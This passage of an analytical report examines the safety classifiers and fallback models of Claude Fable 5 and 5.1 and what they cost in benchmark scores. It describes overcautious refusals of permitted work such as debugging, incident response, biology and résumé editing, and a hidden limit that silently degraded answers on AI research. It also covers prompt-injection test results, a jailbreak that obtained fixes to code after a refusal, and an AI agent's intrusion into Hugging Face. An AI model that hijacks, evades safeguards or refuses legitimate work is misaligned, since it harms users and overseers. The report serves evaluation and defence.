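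The result in biology was the opposite. LatchBio, a biology software company, put Fable 5.1 through 10,552 runs in September. Fable refused every long task and answered only 7 of 100 tasks on a benchmark called TxBench-PP. This left too few answers for LatchBio to make a fair numerical comparison with Opus 5. The seven answered tasks were also unlikely to be typical, because refusals depended on the subject. Fable nearly always refused tasks about pathogens but never refused those about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

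Refusal rates also depended on the software running the model. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi, but 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. With Opus 5, Claude Code instead produced more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. This may be because each program adds its own instructions and presents files differently, so a gate receives different text for the same task.

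On the benchmarks outside biosecurity, most of these refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a file in a common format for single-cell data. The gate may therefore have reacted to the data instead of the question. If so, rewording the question would not help.

### Agents' Last Exam

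The gates also interrupted many long professional tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of more than 1,000 such tasks in 55 fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. Its evaluators reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, 17.6% on tasks that its gates diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.

These figures do not fit the evaluators' report that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. If 35% of the tasks had a 17.6% pass rate and the rest had 22.8%, the composite would be

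0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%

A composite of 22.0% implies that the gates diverted only about 15% of the tasks. Perhaps the 35% includes every task that triggered a refusal in at least one of several attempts, while the pass rates come from single attempts. The evaluators may also have given some tasks more weight than others, or calculated the figures from different sets of tasks. The published numbers fit any of these explanations.

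The 5.2-point difference between the two groups doesn't measure how much the gates reduced performance either, because the groups contain different tasks. The gates mostly flagged science tasks, which could be harder than office work. Long tasks also tend to be harder, and they give the gates more chances to act.

Fable's gates did not affect GPT-5.5, so its results can be used to check whether the diverted tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable completed untouched and 24.0% of the whole set, so it must have passed 24% to 25% of the diverted ones. The diverted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others. Fable's lower pass rate on them is therefore probably due to Opus, which passed only 15.8% of the untouched tasks, or to the switch between models. If Fable would also have been one point behind GPT-5.5 on the diverted tasks, the gates lowered its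 overall score by one to two points and widened its deficit from one point to two.

These results all depend on small numbers of tasks. Snorkel AI's page about the benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, lists 147 public tasks. In a set of that size, 35% would be about 51 tasks, and a pass rate of 17.6% would mean nine passes. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 10% to 30%, which includes the 22.8% for untouched tasks.

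### Before and after July 1

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it on July 1, 2026, with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Testers who had scored the June version could run the same tests again. If Anthropic changed nothing else important, a change in the score shows the effect of the new classifier. It doesn't show the combined effect of all the gates, because the June version already had some.

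Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* give results for two of the company's own benchmarks. APEX-SWE tests software engineering. One part covers building and connecting systems, and the other covers debugging from the records that running software produces. APEX-Agents covers law, investment banking and consulting. The table includes Opus 4.8 because it answered the requests that the new classifier blocked. Opus 4.8's scores on the two parts of APEX-SWE are approximate, because they are calculated from its overall score and Fable's lead in debugging.

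| Test | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, July | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, building systems | 61.3% | 59.3% | 47% |
| APEX-SWE, debugging | 69.7% | 50.3% | 44% |
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | 45.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | 42.5% |

Debugging accounts for about nine-tenths of the overall drop on APEX-SWE. If Opus did as well on the diverted attempts as it usually does, the new version must have diverted about three-quarters of the debugging attempts to lose 19.3 points of Fable's 26-point lead over Opus. The same calculation implies that it diverted about a seventh of the attempts at building systems. The real shares could be lower if the gates flagged the tasks where Fable was strongest, or if Opus had difficulty taking over midway.

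Mercor gave the June score a margin of ±6.2 points. If the July score has a similar margin, the true overall drop was probably between 2 and 19 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Mercor took the nearly equal scores on APEX-Agents as a sign that the classifier does not affect this kind of work. That may be true, since contracts and spreadsheets seldom look like cyberattacks. But Opus scored only about one point below Fable, so many diversions could go unnoticed, as they could on OSWorld-Verified.

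Fable's starting score on APEX-Agents also changed, from 45.0% in Mercor's launch report to 43.6% for the original version in the July report. The average number of steps per task in the June runs changed from 22.6 to 14.3 between the two reports, so Mercor had probably altered its setup or its way of counting. This 1.4-point correction to the score is larger than the 0.3-point change found in the repeat test.

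The steepest reported drop was on the debugging part of BridgeBench, another coding benchmark. Fable's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and the new classifier rerouted nine of the twelve tasks. BridgeBench seems to have given those nine little or no credit. If each task counts equally and the maximum is 100, three perfect tasks and nine zeros would give 25. If Fable instead averaged 86.2 on the three tasks it kept, the nine rerouted ones averaged about 6.

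Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be that bad at debugging. If it had averaged 60 on the nine tasks, the total would have been about 67. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from rerouted tasks getting little or no credit, or from failed handoffs, rather than from Opus's ability. With twelve tasks, each one can change the score by more than eight points.

BridgeBench and APEX-SWE agree more closely than their headline results suggest. The new classifier rerouted 75% of the debugging tasks on BridgeBench, and the calculation for APEX-SWE gives 74%. The match could be a coincidence, but both tests indicate that the classifier interfered heavily with debugging. Scores fell by 60 points on BridgeBench and 19 on APEX-SWE, and a user with a working fallback would have had an experience closer to the APEX-SWE result.

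On Arena, a website where users vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, Fable's scores stayed mostly flat with the new classifier. Arena uses Elo ratings, in which a model rated *d* points above its opponent should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Fable at 1665 for code on June 11, 98 points ahead of the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.7. With that lead, Fable should win about 64% of the votes between them.

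If the new classifier diverted a tenth of Fable's answers to a model only as good as Opus 4.7, Fable would win half of those contests and about 62% overall. Its rating lead would shrink by only about ten points, and ratings can drift by that much as votes accumulate in the first weeks. People who vote on Arena also choose their own requests, and few of these are likely to be long debugging sessions with server logs. Ratings could therefore stay flat even if results got much worse for programmers who do that work every day.

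### Scores that go out of date

Anthropic made the gates more precise for Fable 5.1, its September model, and an outside test found a difference in practice. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails in *Agents on Rails*, and wrote that Fable 5.1 "does security work now." It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, tying with Opus 5 for first place in their ranking. Anyone choosing a model from the June and July results would have expected more trouble with security tasks.

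Testing without gates would avoid these shifts, but the score would describe a system that the public can't use. A score with the gates on describes what people could use on the day of the test, but Anthropic can change the gates at any time without changing the model's name. A researcher studying how fast AI is improving needs the score without gates, while a company choosing a coding assistant needs the score with gates on, measured with the fallback settings it plans to use.

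Even a test with the gates on takes extra work to interpret. Claude Code recorded a change of model in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers would have attributed Opus's answers to Fable. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluations because it did not want to hand over its private questions under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

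Comparing scores measured only weeks apart can mislead. On APEX-SWE, Fable 5 scored 10.7 points higher in June than in July, a larger gap than the July version's lead over Opus 4.8.

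## Attack tests with the safeguards switched on

Lower benchmark scores may be acceptable if the gates make the system safer, but whether they do depends on who is attacking. Some attackers are users who want the model's help with something dangerous. Others target the user with prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the user's AI agent reads. Anthropic built Fable's gates mainly to stop the first kind of attacker. But when a gate moves a session to a weaker model, that model also has to resist any hidden instructions.

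Early test results did not cover this side effect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported how well Mythos 5 resisted attacks and applied the result to Fable 5 "by extension." In September, it published tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with the fallback switched on. In one test, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests, so Mythos 5's resistance had almost no bearing on the result.

### Where the successful attacks happened

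Gray Swan, an AI security company, supplied the attacks for most of the September tests. Its external benchmark has 1,804 fixed attacks, chosen because they had worked on many models. For the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that made 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker had already trained on the same scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. In the coding test, Gray Swan also ran a stronger version that had trained for longer and used more varied attacks. For the browser test, Anthropic used attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments.

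The table shows results for Fable 5.1 without the extra protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds to many of its products. The second column shows the share of requests, sessions or test runs that went to a fallback model.

| Test | Went to a fallback model | Successful attacks | Successes involving a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| External benchmark | 23% | 5 of 7,124 | 1 of 5 |
| Coding, original attacker | 95% | 9.26% | all |
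| Coding, stronger attacker | 64% | 56.87% | all |
| Computer use | 10% | 2 of 2,800 | 1 of 2 |
| Browser use | 16% | 29 of 1,100 | 21 of 29 |

The two models differ most in the coding results. The original attacker succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If Fable had been as vulnerable as Opus, about 36 of those 369 attacks would have worked. The stronger attacker also failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable answered. Its overall success rate was 56.87%, and all its successes were among the roughly 64% of requests that Opus answered, so it must have succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests Opus answered.

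In the browser test, sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 in about 121 attempts (11%), and 20 of these succeeded, a rate of about 17%. Sessions fell back to Opus 5 in about 55 attempts (5%), and one succeeded. Fable handled the remaining 924 or so by itself, and eight succeeded, just under 1%. If Fable had handled every attempt and been equally resistant throughout, about ten attacks would have succeeded instead of 29.

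The successes were concentrated in ten of the 110 environments. With ten attempts in each, the 20 successes against Opus 4.8 could have come from as few as two environments, so the 17% is a rough estimate. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

On the external benchmark, attacks succeeded about as often when a fallback model answered (one of 1,653, or 0.06%) as when Fable answered (four of 5,471, or 0.07%). This doesn't show that the fallback was equally safe, because with only one success its true rate could be more than four times Fable's. The result for the older Fable 5 is more informative because more attacks succeeded. It fell back in 60% of runs, and attacks succeeded in 1.13% of those runs and 1.43% of the rest.

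The computer-use test had only two successes in total, so it can't show whether the fallback mattered.

### How much of the difference comes from the fallback model

These tests don't compare Fable and its fallback on the same requests. The gates decided which requests Fable answered, and those may have contained less dangerous attacks. The first detector reads the model's internal activations, so a gate may also have acted just as Fable was starting to follow a hidden instruction. If Opus then carried out the instruction, the attack would count as a success against Opus even though it had begun to work on Fable. A clean comparison would run the same attacks on Mythos 5.1 with no fallback, but Anthropic's September system card doesn't report that result.

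The attacks may also have been better suited to the fallback model. The automated attacker had trained against earlier Claude models, and the browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might have found weaknesses that these tests missed. The external benchmark's attacks were not tailored to the Claude models that served as fallbacks, which may explain why its result was different.

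Still, separate evidence suggests that Opus 4.8 is easy to hijack in a browser. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports results from Anthropic's own tests in May, when Opus 4.8 handled all the tasks instead of only those that a gate had flagged. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 5.9% for Mythos Preview, an early restricted model. The September tests used different environments, so these rates aren't directly comparable with Fable 5.1's.

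Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 did worse than some other Claude models against the original coding attacker almost entirely because of the cyber gate's fallback. Claude Sonnet 5, which never fell back in that test, was hijacked in 0.3% of attempts. No attack succeeded on a request that Fable itself answered, but a user who looked only at the overall scores might have concluded that Fable was much easier to hijack than Sonnet.

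### What extra protection changes

Many of Anthropic's products have further defenses against prompt injection. One is a set of probes that inspect the results of an agent's tool calls before the model acts on them. Another is auto mode, which combines these probes with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. A weak fallback model matters less if these defenses stop the attacks that would have succeeded against it.

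With the probes on, the original coding attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05%, and the stronger attacker's fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, so the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For Sonnet 5, they lowered the stronger attacker's success rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Against the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 was therefore slightly safer than Sonnet 5 with the probes on, although it had been much less safe without them. The probes may have helped Sonnet 5 less because they failed to detect the same attacks that it failed to resist, which is the kind of correlated error described in the theory section.

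In the browser test, auto mode stopped all 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate was probably below 0.3%. One attack succeeded on Fable 5 with auto mode on, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no auto-mode results for the two coding tests, where the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios with only the probes on.

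The coding tests were also deliberately severe. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and could try each one 200 times. A real attacker would usually know less about the target and would risk detection with every attempt. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing configurations than for predicting how often attacks on ordinary users will succeed.

### Protection from dangerous users

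The fallback model's weakness is meant to limit how much it can help someone carry out a cyberattack. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The gates flagged Fable 5.1 so consistently on tests of cyberattack skills that Anthropic considers its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. A flagged user therefore gets little more help than they could get by choosing Opus 4.8 directly.

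A classifier meant to detect cyberattacks should flag many of the coding scenarios, because they contain attacks. The 95% and 64% fallback rates therefore can't be treated as false positive rates, and they are weak evidence of how often the gates interrupt ordinary programming.

The safeguards did much better in tests where the user was the attacker. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did produce one, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Another company, 10a Labs, tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon. In a Gray Swan test, an automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

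Attackers can sometimes get past the gates. In Anthropic's internal test, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model for each task and return to an earlier point after a block. It succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong. The newer gates therefore seem about as hard to get past as the older ones, even though they blocked less of the harmless security work.

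Falling back to a weaker model protects others from a dangerous user because that model is less useful for an attack. It does much less to protect a user from prompt injection, because a weaker model can also forward private messages or delete files, and it may be easier to hijack. The fallback still helps if the hijacker wants the agent to carry out an advanced cyberattack from inside a company's network.

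### When the fallback model answers what Fable would refuse

The fallback can also weaken protection against misuse, because a gate doesn't check whether the main model would have refused. If Fable would have refused a harmful request, handing the request to another model gives the attacker a second chance of getting an answer.

In June, Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it expected the two to be similarly aligned because they were the same underlying model. An aligned model here means one that rarely deceives users, helps with misuse or takes unauthorized actions. Anthropic later ran an automated audit of the September pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which AI investigators put each model through many simulated situations and other software scored its behavior. Across about 720 investigations per model, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored as slightly less aligned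 than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes this to the fallback models answering some requests that Mythos would have refused.

Fable and Mythos differed in more than the fallback. Fable had every classifier switched on, while Mythos had all except the cyber classifiers, and its classifiers could block a conversation but not hand it to another model. Because it lacked the cyber classifiers, Mythos was slightly more likely than Fable to help with forbidden cyberattacks, although Fable's overall score was slightly worse.

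The audit also focused more on whether a model would help than on how much damage its help could do. Suppose a gate flags 100 harmful requests and sends them to a fallback model, which refuses 80 of them. Fable would have refused 90, so the gate doubles the number of harmful answers from 10 to 20. Total harm still falls if the average harmful answer from the fallback model does less than half as much damage as one from Fable. This seems plausible for an advanced cyberattack, but for a simple request that either model could fulfill, the gate would increase the harm.

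A handoff doesn't always make a refusal less likely. With the extra safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in a coding test, while Opus 5 refused 83.6%. But in a test of harmful tasks on a simulated computer, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Opus 5 also did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the main alignment audit, so Opus 4.8, which receives the flagged cybersecurity requests, may be responsible for more of the decline.

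### Refusing or choosing a different fallback

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* argues that users should be able to turn the fallback off and let the task fail, or at least fall back to Opus 5, which its author considers much safer. The browser results support using Opus 5. One of about 55 attack attempts succeeded against it, compared with 20 of about 121 against Opus 4.8.

Making Opus 5 the first fallback might only add a step before many of the same requests reached Opus 4.8, because Opus 5's cyber gate also falls back to that model. Against the original coding attacker, 57% of Opus 5's requests ended up at Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 90.93% of the time, and some of those worked on Opus 5 itself. Removing Opus 5's gate would avoid the second handoff but give flagged users a model with stronger cyberattack skills.

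Anthropic could instead look for a fallback model that is weak at cyberattacks but hard to hijack. A model can have both qualities, although an older model will often be worse at both carrying out cyberattacks and resisting hijacking. Sonnet 5 resisted hijacking better than Opus 5 in the browser test and both coding tests, though not in the computer-use test. Whether it would be a good replacement also depends on how well it completes users' harmless tasks and how much it would help a dangerous user.

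Refusing every flagged request would avoid the fallback model's weaknesses. In the browser test, this would have prevented 21 of the 29 successful attacks, but it would have meant stopping about 16% of attempts. In ordinary use, every false positive would stop harmless work. Developers who use the API can already choose this by leaving the fallback off. For an agent that reads strangers' email and can send money, a failed task may be much less harmful than a hijacked one, while a programmer working only on trusted files might reasonably prefer the fallback.

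## What users reported and what the developers changed

Unlike benchmarks and attack tests, users' complaints show how a gate's mistake affects work that someone needs to finish. Complaints about Claude Fable 5 began within hours of its release on June 9, 2026. Anthropic changed the gates at least four times over the next three months.

### The first complaints

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* also lists bug reports from that week. One user could not get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect, someone who designs protections for software. Another asked Anthropic to let Fable work on lab management systems that aren't used for research.

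Some people at Anthropic agreed that the gates were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company had expected to block some harmless requests at first but wanted to release the model as soon as it could.

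These reports are good evidence of how the gates can fail. The résumé case suggests that the cybersecurity gate sometimes reacted to the subject of a text instead of what the user wanted done with it. The reports are weaker evidence about causes. Confirming that "cancer" was the trigger would require sending the same prompts with and without the word.

As with Codex, complaints can't establish error rates. Ten public complaints a day could mean that the gates wrongly interrupted 1,000 users and 1 in 100 complained, or that they wrongly interrupted 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 complained. If complaints drop after launch week, the gates may have improved or users may have given up.

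In August, Anthropic explained why it had blocked almost all biology at launch. Its tests had found that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help unavailable elsewhere. Skilled attackers could also disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by "weeks or months," so Anthropic launched with the broad block to let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

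Whether this was a good trade depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic had delayed Fable, a biologist would have had to use an Opus model anyway, so sending a biology question to Opus left that biologist little worse off than a delay would have. The more precise classifier arrived 59 days after launch, so the early release gave other users up to two months of extra access, less the weeks in June when nobody could use Fable. The argument is weaker for people whose sessions stopped partway through a task, since they might have finished the work on Opus without interruption.

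### The hidden limit on AI research

The angriest reaction was to the safeguard that weakened answers about frontier AI development without telling the user. It began after people read about the safeguard in a paragraph of Anthropic's 319-page system card, not after users noticed bad answers. Without that disclosure, there might have been no complaints.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, objected to losing access to leading models "in an under the table fashion." Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried that the limit would affect people who build AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that the policy would increase Anthropic's power, because the company could still use its best model for frontier research. Fortune (2026) quoted his proposal that the leading lab agree not to use its top model for that work,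 while everyone else could.

Anthropic had defended the safeguard as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. But a day after the launch, a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff," apologized, and said it would make the limit visible. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers.

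A visible limit probably needs a wider safety margin because people can see when to try again. Suppose a forbidden request has a 20% chance of getting past the gate, and each new wording has the same independent chance. A user who can't tell that the gate has weakened an answer has little reason to reword the request, but one who gets a notice can try ten wordings, with an 89% chance that at least one gets through. To bring that back to 20%, Anthropic would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 2.2%. With the same classifier, that means lowering the threshold and blocking more harmless requests.

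Users also notice more of the false positives when the limit is visible. Hiding the limit could have affected fewer harmless requests, but it made every answer on the subject less trustworthy. An AI researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the gate had weakened it, even by asking again. With a visible limit, the researcher at least knows when to use another model.

### Export controls and the July classifier

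On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, described the method in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The researchers took code with known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities and asked Fable to "review the code for security issues." When Fable refused, they asked the models to fix the code, then manually turned the results into scripts that tested the fixes.

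Moussouris argued that the controls harmed American cyber defense, and Willison called the situation absurd because fixing bugs is what coding models are for. Anthropic's tests suggested that the method gave attackers little, because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

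The wide safety margin had contributed to both the refusal and the jailbreak, because if Fable had agreed to review the code, the researchers would have had no refusal to get around. A wide margin protects against serious jailbreaks but creates more minor ones, since getting the gate to allow a harmless request it had blocked also counts as a jailbreak. Officials who count jailbreaks without weighing what each one allows could conclude that a stricter gate is less secure.

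Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and released Fable again on July 1. The classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Mercor's debugging score for Fable fell by about 19 points. The technique began with a request to fix code, so a classifier trained to catch it could easily mistake ordinary debugging for it.

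By Anthropic's account, then, the extra false positives prevented little harm, since other models offered the same help. But the new classifier probably helped end the suspension, which affected far more work than the gates did. If the gates moved 5% of Fable sessions to Opus, and everyone used Opus during the 19 days without Fable, the suspension moved as many sessions as the gates would in 380 days.

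After the release, Anthropic published the rules behind its cybersecurity gates. They divide requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | block all |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (authorized break-in attempts), writing exploits | block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
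| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | debugging, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | allow |

Even the strictest category includes some legitimate work. Anthropic notes that defenders regularly practice evading security software and copying data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they are common in real attacks. Debugging is in the benign category, so the extra blocks from the July classifier were mistakes under Anthropic's own rules.

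### Hugging Face's incident responders

Two weeks after Fable's return, the gates hindered people responding to a real attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent had used a malicious dataset to run code on one machine, then stolen credentials and moved into other parts of the network over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

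Hugging Face first sent the analysis to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

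A later Hugging Face report named the models. Fortune (2026) wrote that Claude Opus and Fable had "refused a large part of that work." *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by noze, adds that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. OpenAI disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had driven the attack.

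Anthropic's published rules list log analysis and incident response as benign, so blocking this work was a false positive even under the company's narrow definition. The case was hard for a classifier, though, because a responder and an attacker could paste in the same code and ask what it does. Falling back to another model doesn't help if that model also refuses, as Opus apparently did for much of the work.

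The case shows that a false positive can matter a great deal at the wrong moment, but Hugging Face did not report how much time it lost before switching models. It had the equipment and staff to run a large model itself, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. A smaller company without an alternative ready could have lost much more time.

People drew different lessons from it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag defenders' accounts. Delangue's business depends on open models, which gives him a reason to stress this. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, went further, arguing there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

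Hugging Face was more cautious in its own post. It called the problem a gap to plan for and wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." It advised defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

### New rules for biology

On August 7, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the rules in the classifier's constitution, mainly to describe harmless uses in more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. The staff then retrained the classifier on the new rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

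Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, noted that users had reported sessions stopping mid-task before the update, and called the change "a rewrite, not a removal." In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The update was meant to help people who want to understand symptoms, interpret lab results or learn biology, and to let Fable support healthcare workers with more clinical tasks.

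Fable continued to hand over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which excluded professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic gave the examples of vaccines and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of a snake venom. In LatchBio's September tests, Fable 5.1 refused every long biology task, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of what remained blocked.

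The 85% reduction is good for users, but it doesn't show whether safety suffered. Anthropic could have achieved it partly by improving the classifier and partly by letting through requests that looked slightly more suspicious. To tell these apart, readers would need the rate of missed harmful requests before and after the change, which Anthropic did not publish with the update. For example, if the classifier went from missing 1 in 100 harmful requests to missing 3, it would still catch most of them, but three times as many would get through.

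### Fewer interruptions in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, addressed the complaints about cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told Claude Code users to expect the cybersecurity gates to intervene about 60% less often per session. The gates let through requests to search source code for vulnerabilities, the kind of request that Fable had refused from the Amazon researchers in June. Requests for penetration testing and writing exploits still went to an Opus model.

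Some of the reduction came from allowing a kind of work that the gates used to block. Suppose the old gates intervened 100 times, 40 of them because someone was looking for vulnerabilities. Allowing that work would cut the total to 60, even if the classifier made as many mistakes as before on everything else. Cutting the total from 60 to 40 would then mean removing only a third of the remaining interventions. Users benefit from both steps, but only the second requires a more accurate classifier.

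The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which may mean the stricter ones from July. If the July classifier had doubled interventions from 100 to 200, a 60% cut would leave 80, only a fifth fewer than at launch. How the July change actually affected interventions is unknown, but in its system card Anthropic also compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch and reports fewer false positives.

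Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the release as a response to customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one person's account of his own customers, and his company benefits when people want to switch between models. Still, live counts leave out users like these.

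Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. That figure compares the August update with Fable 5 at launch, so users who already had the update should not have expected another drop of that size.

Despite the September changes, an Anthropic help page tells users of both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to expect high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity tasks.

### Access for identified users

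Better classifiers can't fully solve the problem of dual-use work, because the text of a request often doesn't show who sent it or whether they have permission. Trusted-access programs check users first and then relax some of the gates for them.

A gate can be much less worthwhile for vetted users than for the public. Suppose attackers send 50 of every 1,000 penetration-testing requests from the public, but only 1 of every 1,000 from vetted professionals. Blocking 1,000 requests from the public would then stop 50 from attackers and 950 from legitimate users, compared with 1 and 999 for the vetted group. The vetting has to be good, though, and a stolen vetted account is more useful to an attacker than a stolen ordinary one.

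Anthropic has two such programs. In September, the Cyber Verification Program gave defenders some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models soon. The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology gates on Mythos 5.1 for professional research but keeps the other safeguards. Anthropic developed the life sciences program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time Fable 5.1 came out.

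The June suspension showed how valuable it can be for a developer to know its users. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to a group of US organizations that it knew. It lifted the controls on Fable 5, the model for the general public, four days later.

Many people with legitimate work remain outside these programs. In September, only some US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more organizations in the US and abroad. The two programs cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, so they don't help researchers whose work triggers the limit on frontier AI development. Students and volunteers who maintain free software may find it harder than companies to prove that their work is legitimate.

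After the Hugging Face attack, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said that no leading AI company offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. That may have been too strong, since OpenAI had announced its Trusted Access program in February, but a company that first discovers the restrictions during an attack may not have time to apply. Delangue told Forlini that open models let his team do the work "without asking anyone's permission," though attackers can use them without permission too.

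## How to measure the cost to the whole system

The cost of a gate is the work that users would have finished without it, plus the time they lose to it.

### From flags to lost work

Take one kind of task, such as debugging or interpreting lab results. Let *N* be the number of harmless tasks of that kind and *f* the share that the gate flags. Let *a* be the full model's success rate on the flagged tasks, and *b* the success rate of whatever the user gets instead. The number of successes lost is

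*N* × *f* × (*a* − *b*)

and the total is the sum over all kinds of task. This is the theory section's formula for lost accuracy, applied to whole tasks instead of single requests.

Suppose users bring 10,000 harmless tasks, the gate flags 5% of them, and the full model would succeed on 80% of the flagged ones. The gate then affects 500 tasks, 400 of which would have succeeded.

| What users get on the 500 flagged tasks | Successes | Successes lost |
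|---|---|---|
| a fallback model that succeeds on 65% | 325 | 75 |
| a fallback model that succeeds on 40% | 200 | 200 |
| a refusal | 0 | 400 |

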